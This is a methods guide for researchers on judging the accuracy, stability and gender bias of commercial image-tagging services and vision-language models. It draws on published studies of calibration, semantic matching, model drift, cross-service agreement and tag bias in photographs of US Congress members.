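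Researchers can prompt a vision-language model to report its confidence, but the answer may be useless. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) tested two small open-weight models on 100 food photographs, each with four possible answers, in one clean and 18 degraded versions. Qwen2-VL's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90, even when its accuracy fell to 22%. SmolVLM gave a usable number in only one of five pilot attempts.

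The probability that Qwen2-VL assigned to the words of its answer was a much better guide to whether the answer was right than the confidence it stated. Ferdous measured how often a right answer scored higher than a wrong one, which would be 50% by chance. For pictures shrunk heavily and enlarged again, it was 95% using the probability and 50% using the stated confidence. Each figure rests on only about eight wrong answers, so both are imprecise, but the probability also did better in most of the other conditions.

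The study also shows that a model can look well calibrated on a reliability diagram when it states nearly the same confidence every time, even though that number doesn't help anyone find the errors. On clean pictures, Qwen2-VL was right 99% of the time and almost always stated a confidence of about 0.9, so its point was near the diagonal. Ferdous also cites a 2025 study by Borszukovszki and colleagues, which found that the larger models GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus remained overconfident as picture quality fell. All of these models are now old, so researchers should test stated confidence on their own pictures before using it.

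### Exact words and near-synonyms

If a person writes "bicycle" and a service returns "bike", a strict comparison counts this as an error. Kubany, Ben Ishay and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of State-of-the-Art Deep Learning APIs for Image Multi-Label Classification*, tested how much such mismatches affect the ranking of tagging services. The 2020 revision of the study covers 13 systems: six commercial services and seven free models trained mainly on ImageNet. Kubany and colleagues took the first 1,000 labelled pictures from each of two public collections, Visual Genome and Google's Open Images, and compared the collections' labels with each system's top five tags.

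They scored the tags in two ways. Exact matching required the same word. Semantic matching used word2vec, a method that turns each word into a list of numbers based on the words that usually appear near it. If $p$ is the list for the service's tag and $q$ is the list for the collection's label, their similarity is

$$\frac{p\cdot q}{\lVert p\rVert\,\lVert q\rVert}$$

A tag counted as correct if its similarity to one of the picture's labels was above 0.4. The table gives the precision of the commercial services and the best free model.

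| System | Visual Genome, exact | Visual Genome, semantic | Open Images, exact | Open Images, semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 25% | 40% | 42% | 57% |
| IBM | 16% | 34% | 17% | 31% |
| Imagga | 16% | 35% | 16% | 28% |
| Clarifai | 12% | 27% | 14% | 28% |
| Google | 11% | 35% | 15% | 26% |
| Wolfram | 4% | 29% | 9% | 23% |
| InceptionResNet-v2 (free) | 6% | 41% | 2% | 22% |

With exact matching, Microsoft's service came first in both collections, followed by IBM's and Imagga's. With semantic matching, InceptionResNet-v2 rose from far behind to just ahead of Microsoft's service on Visual Genome. On Open Images, all the commercial services stayed ahead of the free models.

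The scoring probably explains part of the free models' success on Visual Genome. Most of them returned groups of synonyms, such as "mailbox" and "letter box", so their top five objects came with about ten words. Visual Genome also has about 14 labelled objects per picture, compared with about four in the Open Images sample. With that many words and objects and a lenient matching rule, many matches are likely to be accidental.

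Semantic matching can accept tags that aren't among an image's labels and reject tags that seem reasonable. The 25 labels for one street scene include "bike", "car", "parking meter" and "man". A free model called MobileNet-v2 returned "parking meter", "rickshaw", "police van", "taxi" and "crutch". Exact matching accepted one of these tags and semantic matching accepted three, although only "parking meter" is among the labels. Clarifai returned "city", "vehicle", "people", "road" and "street", which all seem reasonable, but semantic matching accepted only two.

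Counting synonyms as matches makes comparisons fairer when vocabularies differ. In an example from Kubany and colleagues, a picture is labelled "bicycle", "child", "helmet", "road" and "tree", and a service returns "bike", "boy", "trail", "tree", "grass" and "flower". Exact matching accepts only "tree", while semantic matching would also accept "bike", "boy" and "trail".

But "boy" is more specific than "child" and could be wrong, and a trail through a forest is not a road. Word2vec rates two words as similar when people use them in similar contexts, as they also do with opposites and alternatives such as "man" and "woman". A service that mixed up men and women could therefore get a perfect semantic score, which would make the score useless for a study of gender.

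A fixed list of equivalent tags is safer. Zhang and colleagues reduced 6,449 tags to 4,585 groups by checking synonyms manually and in WordNet, among other methods. A study with ten tags of interest needs only a short list. The study should count a narrower tag as correct for a broader category, such as "beagle" for "dog", but not the reverse, because most dogs are not beagles.

### Incomplete and wrong labels

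Even with exact matching, the result depends on whether tags outside the collection's labels count as wrong. For Google's service on Open Images, Kubany and colleagues report a precision of 15% when calculated picture by picture and 82% when calculated from totals for all the labels. The gap is most likely because tags outside the test set's 263 labels count as wrong in the lower figure but are left out of the higher one. They suspect that Google trained its service on Open Images, which would inflate both figures.

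*Peer-Ranked Precision* (Abdoli, Lewin and colleagues, 2025) tested Amazon's service on 10,610 photographs from an online photography game. At a threshold of 50, the service averaged 14% precision and 42% recall. It often returned 10 to 30 tags for pictures to which people had given fewer than ten labels. If a picture has ten human labels and 20 tags, precision can't exceed 50% even if every tag is true. The paper also advertises a similar labelled dataset for sale, so a low score for Amazon supports its sales pitch.

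In a test reported in an appendix to *Donate or Create?* (2025), GPT-4o listed the contents of social media pictures in phrases of one or two words. Only 10 of the 673 phrases were false, a precision of 98.5%. The gap between this and Amazon's 14% is too large to attribute to better technology alone. Amazon's tags had to match a short list of human labels, whereas GPT-4o's phrases apparently only had to be true of the picture. The GPT-4o test also didn't measure recall, so the model could have left out many things.

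A third approach is to count pictures with at least one matching tag. *Diverse, Difficult, and Odd Instances (D2O)* (2023) did this for 576 pictures chosen to be hard to recognise. Microsoft's tags shared at least one word with the human tags for 46% of the pictures, and Google's for 40%. Under this measure, four wrong tags don't matter if the fifth matches, but a correct tag doesn't count if it is worded differently from the human tags. A reference sample in which coders answer the same yes-or-no question about every picture avoids all these problems, because it has a human answer for each category.

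Wrong labels can also make some tools look worse than others. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had people relabel 31,250 pictures from ImageNet, which gives each picture only one label. About 38% of the pictures needed more than one, and 4% fitted none of the categories. With the new labels, the accuracy of a 2024 version of GPT-4o rose from 76% to 82%, while the best specialised classifier stayed at 90%. That classifier had been trained on ImageNet, so it had probably learned some of the old labels' quirks.

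Part of GPT-4o's gain was automatic, because Kisel and colleagues counted any answer as correct for pictures that fitted no category. But the new labels still contained mistakes. When people rechecked single-label pictures where GPT-4o's answer differed from the new label, they replaced the label with GPT-4o's answer or added its answer in about half the cases.

Vision-language models also sometimes give an answer that isn't on the list of categories. With the original labels, LLaVA-OneVision, an open-weight model, scored 43% when Kisel and colleagues counted such answers as wrong. Its score rose to 53% when they replaced each one with the most similar category, and to 62% when they let the model answer freely and then matched each answer to the closest category. Researchers who use a codebook should decide in advance how to treat answers outside it, and report how many there were.

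### Noisy, rotated and dark pictures

Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017), in *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, tested Google's service in April 2017 by adding random specks to pictures. They changed about 5% of the colour values to the lowest or highest possible value, then raised the share in steps of 5% until all the tags differed from those for the original picture. Across 100 ImageNet pictures, this required changing 14.25% of the values on average, and never more than 35%. People could still easily recognise the objects.

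Wrong tags could have high scores. Google's service tagged a clean picture of a gazelle as "gazelle", but after the researchers added 10% noise, its top tag was "ecosystem", with a score of 84. Filtering out the noise restored almost the same list of tags, with every score within one point of the original. This kind of noise is uncommon in phone pictures but could affect a study of old scans, so researchers working with scans should first test a filter on the reference sample.

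Rotation is easier to fix. *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images* (2019) found that rotating a picture could change Google's tags, and that correcting the rotation before sending the picture mostly restored them. Researchers should turn their pictures upright before tagging, especially if they have converted the files to another format.

The broadest test of how picture quality affects these services measured face detection, not tagging. For *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection*, Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson (2021) altered each of 66,662 pictures in 15 ways, including blur, simulated weather and compression, at five levels of severity. In May 2021 they sent the resulting pictures, about 5 million in all, to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. For every service and dataset, the number of detected faces changed in at least 7% of the altered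 pictures. The researchers treated each service's count on the clean picture as correct, so the test measures stability and does not count faces that the service never found as errors.

Newer models seem to handle most kinds of image damage better. In Ferdous's test, Qwen2-VL identified 99% of the clean food pictures and at least 87% of those with heavy compression, blur, glare or tilt. Under severe darkness, its accuracy fell to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, and SmolVLM's fell from 97% to 42%. Neither the models' stated confidence nor their internal probabilities were much help in detecting these errors.

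The results for milder damage are probably too optimistic for research use, because the wrong options in the food test were random dishes. Kisel and colleagues found that replacing random options with ones a classifier often confuses lowered accuracy by 10–15%. Telling a protest from a street festival is more like choosing between these easily confused options. A study that compares daytime and evening protests should therefore measure recall separately for each, because a model that misses protests in the dark would make evening protests look rarer than they are.

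## Checking whether tags agree across services and over time

Precision and recall from a reference sample describe one service at one time. Another service, or the same one a year later, may return different tags for the same photographs, and the difference is sometimes large enough to change a study's findings.

*In the AI of the beholder* compared three popular tagging services on about 10,000 outdoor photographs from three social media platforms. The photographs came from green and blue spaces (places with vegetation or water) in Haifa, Israel. The researchers grouped 45 sites by what their photographs had in common, and the groups depended considerably on the service, especially for sites with fewer than 80 photographs. The ranking of outdoor activities also differed substantially between services. A study using only one service would not have revealed either problem.

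### How often three services return the same top tag

Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues (2019), in *Losing Confidence in Quality*, repeatedly sent the same pictures to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's tagging services over 11 months in 2018 and 2019. They used 30 photographs that one of them had taken in an afternoon, 1,650 from their research group's personal photo libraries, and 5,000 from COCO, a public collection of labelled pictures. For each picture, they compared the tags with the highest confidence scores.

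| Pictures | Same top tag from all three | A and B | A and C | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 own photographs | 3% | 7% | 20% | 7% |
| 1,650 personal photographs | 3% | 11% | 14% | 13% |
| 5,000 from COCO | 5% | 12% | 17% | 21% |

The paper doesn't name the services, but it includes details that help identify them. B sorts pictures into 86 categories, which fits Microsoft, and C's function is called "Detect Labels", which fits Amazon. A is therefore presumably Google.

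These percentages are much too low to be estimates of accuracy. For one photograph, the services' top tags were "carrot", "indoor" and "spoon", which could all be correct. Cummaudo and colleagues also compared exact words, so "car" and "automobile" counted as a disagreement. Ties probably raised Service C's agreement with the others, because any of its tied tags could match another service's top tag. Service C gave several tags the same highest score for 57% to 82% of the pictures, depending on the collection. For a cup of hot chocolate, it gave seven tags, from "hot chocolate" to "food", the same top score of 98.49.

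Even when all three services returned the same top tag, their scores could differ widely. All three tagged one picture "food", with scores of 95, 84 and 41. A threshold of 70 for every service would have excluded the tag from one of them.

Comparing the final variable is more useful for a study than comparing the top tags. The researcher applies the rule for "protest" to each service's tags and counts how often the yes-or-no answers differ. When two services disagree about a picture, one of them must be wrong, so if they disagree on 12% of pictures, their error rates add up to at least 12%, and at least one service is wrong on 6% or more.

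### A score for near-synonyms

Berg and Nelimarkka (2023), in *Do you see what I see?*, developed the cross-service label agreement score (COSLAB) to compare services whose vocabularies differ. The score uses word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words), like the word2vec embeddings that Kubany and colleagues used to match tags with human labels. Calculating it takes four steps.

1. Send a picture to two services and collect all the tags.
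2. Look up the list of numbers for every tag.
3. Compare one of the first service's tags with every tag from the second service, and keep the highest similarity. That is the tag's score.
4. Repeat this for the first service's other tags, then do the same in the other direction.

If $B$ is the set of tags from the other service and $\text{sim}$ is the same measure of similarity that Kubany and colleagues used, the score of tag $a$ is

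$$s(a)=\max_{b\in B}\,\text{sim}(a,b)$$

A tag that the other service also returned scores 1. A tag with no related word in the other list scores close to 0.

*Image recognition*, a guide for social scientists, prints both services' tags for a photograph of a park in Taiwan. Google's service returned 32 tags and Microsoft's returned 24, but only "city", "park", "road" and "street" appear in both lists. Those four would score 1. Google's "lane" and "sidewalk" would probably score fairly high because they resemble "road" and "street". Microsoft's "hydrant" has no obvious counterpart in Google's list.

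Berg and Nelimarkka applied the score to 26,230 professional and amateur pictures from eight collections and found that the services disagreed about which tags suited a picture. Nelimarkka and Berg add in *Cross-Service Label Agreement Score* that some tags matched perfectly or nearly so, while about a quarter had no match. That share did not seem to depend on the service or on what the pictures showed. Berg (2024), in *Commercial image recognition representing religion*, describes the same research a little differently, reporting that agreement varied considerably between pairs of services. Microsoft's tags agreed better with Amazon's and with Google's than those two did with each other.

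The number of tags each service returns affects the score. Nelimarkka and Berg asked each service for as many tags as possible and got about ten per picture from Microsoft, 25 from Google and more than 100 from Amazon. A Microsoft tag is therefore more likely to have a close match in Amazon's list than in Google's, simply because Amazon's list is longer. Researchers comparing pairs of services should first cut all the lists to the same length.

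Berg and Nelimarkka suggest two ways of using several services in a study. To explore a collection, researchers can merge all the tags and accept more noise. For stricter work, they can keep only tags that score above a chosen threshold. The software is free. *Reliable image labelling with computer vision* (Nelimarkka, 2025) describes a version for people who don't program. Users drag their pictures into a window, and the program sends the pictures to the services, scores each tag and exports the results to Excel.

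Filtering by score can let wrong tags through, however, because related words count as similar. A wrong "bus" tag could pass because the other service returned "road". A correct tag can also fail because the other service's vocabulary doesn't contain it. Google's service no longer returns gender tags, so it can neither confirm nor contradict Amazon's "woman" tag, and a low score would not distinguish a missing tag from a disagreement. The filter probably favours broad, everyday words that every service uses, which is a problem for a study about something more specific.

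### Why agreement does not prove that the tags are right

A second service, like a second human coder, helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose 200 of 10,000 pictures show a protest, and each of two services finds 160 of them and wrongly tags 98 others. The researcher counts only the pictures that both services tagged.

| | Right | Wrong | Precision | Recall |
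|---|---|---|---|---|
| One service | 160 | 98 | 62% | 80% |
| Both services, with unrelated errors | 128 | 1 | 99% | 64% |
| Both services, with half of the wrong tags in common | 128 | 49 | 72% | 64% |

If the services' errors are unrelated, adding the second service removes almost every wrong tag. If the services share half of their wrong tags, precision rises by only ten points, and the researcher loses 32 real protests. Researchers can't tell from the tags alone which row applies, so people have to code some of the pictures that both services tagged.

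Commercial systems do seem to share many of their errors. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, studied systems that recognise emotions in faces, spoken commands, and positive or negative opinions in text. They did not study image tagging. On their largest set of faces, with 287,401 pictures, the systems from Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ were wrong for between 28% and 36% of the pictures. If their errors had been unrelated, all three would have been wrong together on about 3% of the pictures. They were all wrong on 18%. (The three wrong answers could still differ, because there were seven emotions to choose from.)

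Some pictures are harder than others. In a smaller set of faces that ten people had labelled, the three systems were more likely to all be wrong when those people disagreed. But all three also failed on some faces that people found easy. Toups and colleagues suspect that shared training data or similar model designs explain part of this overlap in errors, but they couldn't test the idea because the companies publish so little.

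Updates didn't fix many of the shared errors. Toups and colleagues looked at cases in which one company's system had improved from one year to the next. On average, only 10% of the improvements were on items that both other systems had got wrong, although these made up 27% of the items the system could have improved on.

Services can also agree because they all leave out the same tag. Berg sent 1,188 pictures of religious life to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Quite a few showed imams teaching in mosques, but no service returned the tag "imam" for any picture. Berg suspects that the companies removed the word. In a comparison of the three services, this would count as perfect agreement that the pictures contained no imams.

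A second service is still useful for choosing which pictures people should code. Many of the errors are in pictures on which the two services disagree, so these pictures can form a separate group in a weighted reference sample. Some of the pictures on which the services agree also need coding. Berg considers manual coding more reliable than tagging services for many research questions.

### The same 597 portraits three years later

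*Drift* is the change over time in the tags a service returns for the same picture. The simplest way to measure it is to send the service the same pictures at two different times.

Six services tagged 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database in October 2018. For *Shifting Our Awareness, Taking Back Tags* (2022), Barlas, Krahn and colleagues sent the same portraits again in August 2021 to the five services still open to them. The table shows how many different tags each service returned for the whole set.

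| Service | Tags in 2018 | No longer returned in 2021 | New in 2021 | Tags in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 32 | 10 | 24 | 46 |
| Clarifai | 95 | 30 | 12 | 77 |
| Google | 47 | 17 | 35 | 66 |
| Imagga | 54 | 7 | 10 | 57 |
| Microsoft | 71 | 9 | 0 | 62 |

About a third of the tags that Amazon, Clarifai and Google returned in 2018 no longer appeared three years later. Some may still be in the services' vocabularies and appear on other pictures, but that makes no difference to a study of portraits. (The paper's figures for Google don't add up, but they are off by only one.)

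In a 2020 announcement, Google Cloud named "person" as a replacement for the tags "man" and "woman". But in 2021 none of the 597 portraits got that tag, though some had received it in 2018. New tags included "human body", "mammal" and "vertebrate". A researcher who had followed the announcement and counted "person" instead of "man" and "woman" would have found no people in the portraits.

Drift in a service can also look like a trend in the images. In 2018, Clarifai tagged 76% of the portraits with an emotion, such as "joy" or "serious". In 2021, it did so for 91% of the same portraits, although the people in them have neutral expressions. If a researcher had tagged each year's portraits of politicians as they appeared, the same drift could have made politicians seem more emotional over time.

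The largest change was in Amazon's gender tags. Barlas and colleagues counted a portrait as "woman" if it had a larger proportion of feminine tags than masculine ones, and as "man" if the reverse was true. They counted ties and portraits without gender tags as neutral. They then compared the results with the gender each person had reported and summarised the agreement with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low. For men in 2018, Amazon's precision was perfect, but its recall was only 0.23, so the F1 score was 2 × (1 × 0.23) / (1 + 0.23), or 0.37.

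| Amazon's gender tags | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, 2018 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Men, 2021 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Women, 2018 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Women, 2021 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.60 |

The set contains 307 women and 290 men, so women make up 51% of it. Judging by the precision and recall, the service counted about 330 women and 67 men in 2018, and about 132 women and 264 men in 2021. The share of women among portraits to which it assigned a clear gender therefore fell from 83% to 33%. The service assigned a clear gender to about 400 portraits in both years, so checking only how often it did so would have missed this shift.

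A stable service isn't necessarily a better one. Microsoft's gender tags hardly changed, but they correctly identified only 4% of the women in 2018 and 6% in 2021. Imagga's tags were similar, with 0.3% and then 3%. (The paper gives Imagga's F1 score for men in 2021 as 0.87, but the precision and recall next to it imply 0.79, so the improvement was smaller than it looks.)

Barlas and colleagues also measured how much each portrait's full list of tags had changed. By this measure, Google's service had changed as little as Microsoft's, with an average distance of 0.014 (0 means no change). But Google's service had lost every gender and age tag. An average over all tags can hide the loss of the ones a study needs, so researchers should check those tags separately.

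### Drift in larger collections

Portraits against a white background are unusual pictures, and *HAPI* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2022) provides a broader test. HAPI, short for "History of APIs", is a public collection of about 1.8 million results from commercial services, which the researchers gathered by sending them the same inputs in different years. For image tagging, they used Google, Microsoft and Everypixel, a smaller company, in October 2020 and February 2022, with pictures from the public collections COCO, PASCAL and MIR.

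They measured accuracy as the number of tags that are both returned and correct, divided by the number that are returned, correct or both. If a picture's correct labels are "dog", "ball" and "grass" and the service returns "dog", "grass", "tree" and "sky", two tags are in both lists and five are in at least one, so the accuracy is 40%.

Between 2020 and 2022, Everypixel's accuracy on COCO's 123,287 pictures fell by more than 20%, and its set of tags changed for over 70% of them. Google's accuracy rose by 1% and overtook Everypixel's. A researcher who had chosen Everypixel in 2020 for its higher accuracy would have had the less accurate of the two services by 2022.

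Whether a service's accuracy rises or falls can even depend on the pictures. Over the same period, Google's accuracy fell by 1% on PASCAL and rose by 3.7% on MIR. A new model may therefore be better on average, as its provider says, without being better for a particular study.

An update that raises overall accuracy can still make a service worse for comparing groups. Microsoft's accuracy on COCO rose by 10%, but the gap in accuracy between pictures of women and pictures of men also grew, so the update may have made the service worse for studies that compare women and men.

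Confidence scores were little help in detecting declines in accuracy. Everypixel's average score rose on all three collections while its accuracy fell. Chen and colleagues suggest that the new version dropped low-scoring tags, some of them correct. This would raise the average score without making any remaining tag more reliable.

*Did the Model Change?* (2021) recommends breaking a change in accuracy down into types of error. In its example, which uses text, accuracy rose by 2 percentage points because the system gained 3 points by labelling fewer negative texts as positive and lost 1 point by missing more positive ones. For a protest tag, this means reporting wrong tags and missed protests separately. If a new model makes 50 fewer wrong tags but misses 50 more protests, its accuracy stays the same, but the number of protests it counts falls by 100.

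The same paper proposes a cheaper way to estimate drift in a large collection. The researcher divides the pictures into groups, sends a few from each to the new version, and then sends more from the groups where the estimate is least certain. Combining the group estimates gives an estimate for the whole collection without paying to tag all of it again.

### What the providers announce

Providers announce some changes, and the table lists the main ones for tagging. Where a provider gave only a number of days, the last date is calculated from the notice.

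| Provider | Change | Last date for the old version |
|---|---|---|
| Google | New tagging model announced October 16, 2020, default from December 4 | About February 2, 2021 |
| Google | New tagging model announced August 23, 2024, default from about November 21 | About February 19, 2025 |
| IBM | Watson tagging service closed to new users on January 7, 2021 | End of December 2021 |
| Microsoft | Image Analysis retires | September 25, 2028 |

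Google Cloud lets customers choose a model by name. During a changeover, "builtin/latest" selects the new model before it becomes the default, and "builtin/legacy" selects the old one for a limited time afterwards. A request that doesn't name a model goes to the default, so a program that runs every month can switch models without any change to its code. Google also reuses these names for different models, so a paper that reports only the name doesn't identify the model. For example, "builtin/legacy" meant one tagging model in January 2021 and another in January 2025.

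The default model can also change back to an earlier version. In May 2022, Google Cloud replaced its model for reading text in pictures, found a bug, and restored the old model three days later until it could fix the bug. A study that processed pictures throughout that month could have results from both models in no obvious order.

The notices don't cover every change. Cummaudo and colleagues sent the same pictures to the services about every eight days between November 2018 and March 2019. Service A's top tag changed for 16% of the personal photographs and 6% of the COCO pictures. If service A is Google, the change came without a notice, because Google Cloud's release notes list no new tagging model in those months. The two rates also differ enough to make a public collection a poor substitute for a study's own pictures when testing for drift.

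A retirement is at least easy to notice, because requests to Microsoft's Image Analysis will fail once it has closed. Microsoft advised customers to have a plan for moving by September 25, 2026, and suggests several replacements, including the GPT models, Content Understanding (another Microsoft product that uses generative AI) and SigLIP (a CLIP-like model from Google). None of them is a new version of the old tagging model, so a long series of Microsoft tags will have a break whichever service the researcher moves to.

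When a service changes its model, researchers can compare the old and new versions only while both are available. Sending both the same random sample of pictures, including some that people have coded, shows how much of any jump in the results comes from the change of model.

### A procedure for tagging and archiving

Cummaudo and colleagues advise developers to assemble pictures that represent their application and send them to the service often. In research, this works best as part of a plan for the whole project.

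1. *Tag everything in one short period.* If a study collects pictures for three years, store the pictures and tag them all at the end, in a few days if possible. If early results are necessary, tag the first pictures for those and then tag them again with the rest.

2. *Send the pictures in random order.* If the model changes halfway through, the change will then affect all years, parties and countries about equally. Sending them by date would turn a change of model into a false trend.

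3. *Name the model in the request if the service allows it.* With Google, this prevents an accidental switch when the default changes, although a new model can still take over the name itself.

4. *Save each response exactly as it arrives.* Keep the full list of tags and scores, the date and time, the model name in the request, any version number in the response, and all the settings. Any cleaning should happen in a copy. In Cummaudo and colleagues' study, for example, two services suddenly changed which tags had capital letters, so a program that compared the raw words would have reported drift where there was none. Berg describes studies of such services as investigating "already lost moments", and the saved responses are the only way for anyone to return to one.

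5. *Set aside a fixed test set from the study's own pictures.* If a change affects a share $c$ of pictures, the chance that at least one of $n$ random test pictures reveals it is $1-(1-c)^n$. With 300 pictures, the chance of noticing a change that affects 1% of them is 95%. A rare tag needs its own test pictures, because a random 300 would include only about six protests if 2% of the collection shows one. Adding 100 pictures that people have coded as protests gives a 95% chance of noticing a change that affects 3% of protests.

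6. *Send the test set at the start, at the end and whenever a notice appears.* A project that lasts for months should also send it every week or two, since some changes come without a notice. This costs very little. At the price Chen and colleagues recorded for Google in 2022, $15 per 10,000 pictures, tagging 400 pictures costs 60 cents.

7. *Ignore tiny changes in the scores.* In Cummaudo and colleagues' study, the top tag's score changed for up to 59% of pictures in one service, but by less than a millionth. What matters is whether a tag appears or disappears at the study's threshold, and whether the final variable changes.

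8. *If the test set reveals a change that matters, tag the whole collection again with one version.* When that is impossible, because the pictures are gone or the cost is too high, code new pictures from after the change and calculate precision and recall separately for each period. The analysis should then treat the date of the change as a break in the series.

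## Testing tags for bias in a real study of politicians' photographs

Tags can be accurate and stable and still distort a comparison between women and men. In *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems*, Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues (2020) tested Google's service for two kinds of bias, using photographs of and by members of the US Congress. A service has *identification bias* if it detects or correctly recognises people in one group less often than people in another. It has *content bias* if it applies tags more often to one group even though they would be true of both.

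Six researchers had planned to study how politicians use images on Twitter, as one of them, Lockhart, explains in *Gender bias in image labeling systems* (2020). They then had questions about the tags, which led them to write a separate paper.

### Two sets of pictures of the same politicians

Testing for bias requires pictures whose content the researcher already knows, but researchers use tagging services because they don't know what is in their pictures. Lockhart calls this a catch-22. The researchers solved it by using a second, much smaller collection of pictures whose content they already knew, called a *control set*.

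The control set contained the official portraits of members of the 115th Congress, which sat from 2017 to 2019. Nearly all the portraits have a plain background, sometimes with a flag, and everyone wears business clothes and looks at the camera. The members' gender, race, age and party are on public record. Because the portraits are so similar, any large difference between the tags for women and men must come from the service or from the few ways in which their portraits differ.

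Laboratory photographs are even more uniform than the congressional portraits, but they leave out details that matter in ordinary pictures. Everyone in the Chicago Face Database wears the same T-shirt, so researchers can't use its portraits to test whether a service tags women's suits as often as men's. The congressional portraits include suits, jewellery and hairstyles.

The main collection contained 198,170 images that the same politicians tweeted between January 2017 and June 2018. Twitter allowed downloads of only the latest 3,200 tweets per account, so some early images from the busiest accounts are missing. Schwemmer and colleagues analysed both collections with Google's service and, as a check, also analysed the portraits with Amazon's and Microsoft's services.

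### Are the tags correct?

At least three crowd workers coded each image in a sample of 9,250 of the tweeted images. The sample gave extra weight to images with rare tags and to images from members of underrepresented groups. Each worker saw 30 images with five possible tags per image, in random order, and selected the tags that applied. Google had given some of the five tags to the image shown and the others to different images.

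Mixing in tags from other images is a good precaution, because workers can't just approve the whole list. They mostly selected Google's tags and rejected the others, and the higher a tag's confidence score, the more workers selected it. Tags with high scores were therefore usually correct.

The test covered only tags with scores of at least 0.75, and many of the random tags must have been easy to reject. Seeing that "motorcycle" doesn't fit a portrait is much easier than deciding between "official" and "businessperson". Like any check of returned tags, the test also doesn't measure recall. According to Lockhart, most studies that use tagging services check only whether the tags are correct.

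Microsoft's service did badly even on this basic check. Its tags for congresswomen's portraits included "cake", "kitchen", "plate", "laptop" and "umbrella", although none of the portraits contained any of these. The first three fit a stereotype about women, but "laptop" and "umbrella" don't, so some of the mistakes may have been unrelated to gender.

### The women Google's service did not find

Schwemmer and colleagues tested for identification bias using Google's object detection, which at that time reported men and women separately. They checked its results for the portraits against each member's recorded gender, and its results for the tweeted images against the crowd workers' answers about whether the image showed any men, women or children.

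| | Recall, women | Recall, men | False-positive rate, women | False-positive rate, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official portraits | 75.5% | 85.8% | near 0% | 1.8% |
| Tweeted images | 25.8% | 45.3% | about 1% | 2.3% |

The service missed many people of both genders in the tweeted images, but it missed women more often. If equal numbers of images showed women and men, women would make up about 36% of the correct detections.

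Google's service rarely mistook women for men. Its false-positive rate for men was 1.8%, and because the only portraits without a man are those of women, this means it found a man in about two of the roughly 110 portraits of congresswomen. It failed to find a woman in about 27, so in most of those it either found nobody or found a person without assigning a gender.

The 10-point gap in the portraits has a margin of error of about 9 points because they include only about 110 women. The gap in the tweeted images comes from far more pictures but has more possible explanations. For example, women may have stood further from the camera or appeared more often in crowded group photographs. Neither explanation applies to the portraits, where one person fills most of the frame. The two results together are therefore much better evidence of identification bias than either one alone.

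### Conditional demographic parity

The simplest test for content bias is whether a tag appears on the same share of women's and men's pictures. This standard, called demographic parity, is too strict for many tags. No congresswoman wore a necktie in her portrait, so a service that tagged neckties perfectly would fail the test.

Schwemmer and colleagues instead used *conditional demographic parity*, which compares only pictures with the same relevant content. The idea comes from research on fairness in decisions about people. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, give the example of judges deciding whom to detain before trial. Among defendants with the same number of prior convictions, Black and white defendants should be detained at equal rates. For tags, the condition is

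$$P(T=1\mid C=c,\ G=\text{woman})=P(T=1\mid C=c,\ G=\text{man})$$

Here $T$ is 1 if the picture has the tag, $C$ is the relevant content and $G$ is the person's gender. For the tag "suit", the condition requires equal recall for women and men when $c$ means "the person is wearing a suit", and equal false-positive rates when $c$ means "the person is not wearing a suit".

Suppose 100 women and 100 men are all wearing suits, and a service gives the tag "suit" to 40 of the women and 80 of the men. Every tag is correct, so precision is 100%, but the tags would make it look as if men wore suits twice as often as women.

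A service could learn this bias from its training pictures. If nearly all the men in those pictures wear suits and almost none of the women do, a model may learn that "suit" is unlikely to be right for someone with long hair. It may then leave the tag off a picture of a woman in a suit.

The result depends on which content the researcher holds constant. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) warns that people can manipulate the test by choosing a convenient condition, so researchers should choose it before they see the tags. *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (2024) points out that measuring the disparity is also difficult because it requires a comparison at every level of the relevant features. Three yes-or-no features already produce eight groups, so 110 women would average fewer than 14 per group. A control set largely avoids this problem because most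 of the content is already the same in every picture.

### Hair, job titles and smiles

Hair is the clearest example of content bias in the study. Schwemmer and colleagues counted by hand how many portraits show it. A hat hides the hair in 2% of the women's portraits. Among the men, 3% are completely bald and another 7% have hair only at the sides. Even if that 7% counts as having no visible hair, women are only 1.1 times as likely as men to have visible hair (98% versus 90%).

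Google's service gave the tag "hairstyle" to more than half of the women and hardly any of the men. If it had tagged men's visible hair as often as women's, at least 46% of the men would have had the tag.

Hair length may explain why "hairstyle" went mostly to women, since the word suggests hair long enough to style and no congressman had long hair. But it would not explain why "black hair" and "brown hair", which describe only colour, also went mostly to women. More of the men may be grey, so a stricter test would compare only women and men whose hair is visibly brown.

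Schwemmer and colleagues found the most gendered tags with a chi-squared test, which checks whether a tag is related to a person's gender more strongly than chance would explain. They kept tags with a p-value of 0.01 or less. If they had tested 300 unbiased tags, about three would have passed by chance, so a single surprising tag near the cutoff is weak evidence. Groups of related tags, such as those for hair, are much more convincing.

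To measure the overall pattern, three of the researchers sorted the tags into categories such as occupation and physical traits. They then used a negative binomial regression, a statistical model for counts. In a simplified form, it is

$$\log \mu=b_0+b_1\,\text{woman}+b_2\,\text{nonwhite}+b_3\,\text{party}+b_4\,\text{age}$$

where $\mu$ is the expected number of tags in a category. The ratio between women and men is $e^{b_1}$, after adjusting for race, party and age. Women's portraits had an expected 5.3 tags for physical traits, compared with 1.8 for men's, a ratio of about 2.9. For occupation, women's portraits had 3 tags and men's had 4.7. Men also received more clothing tags.

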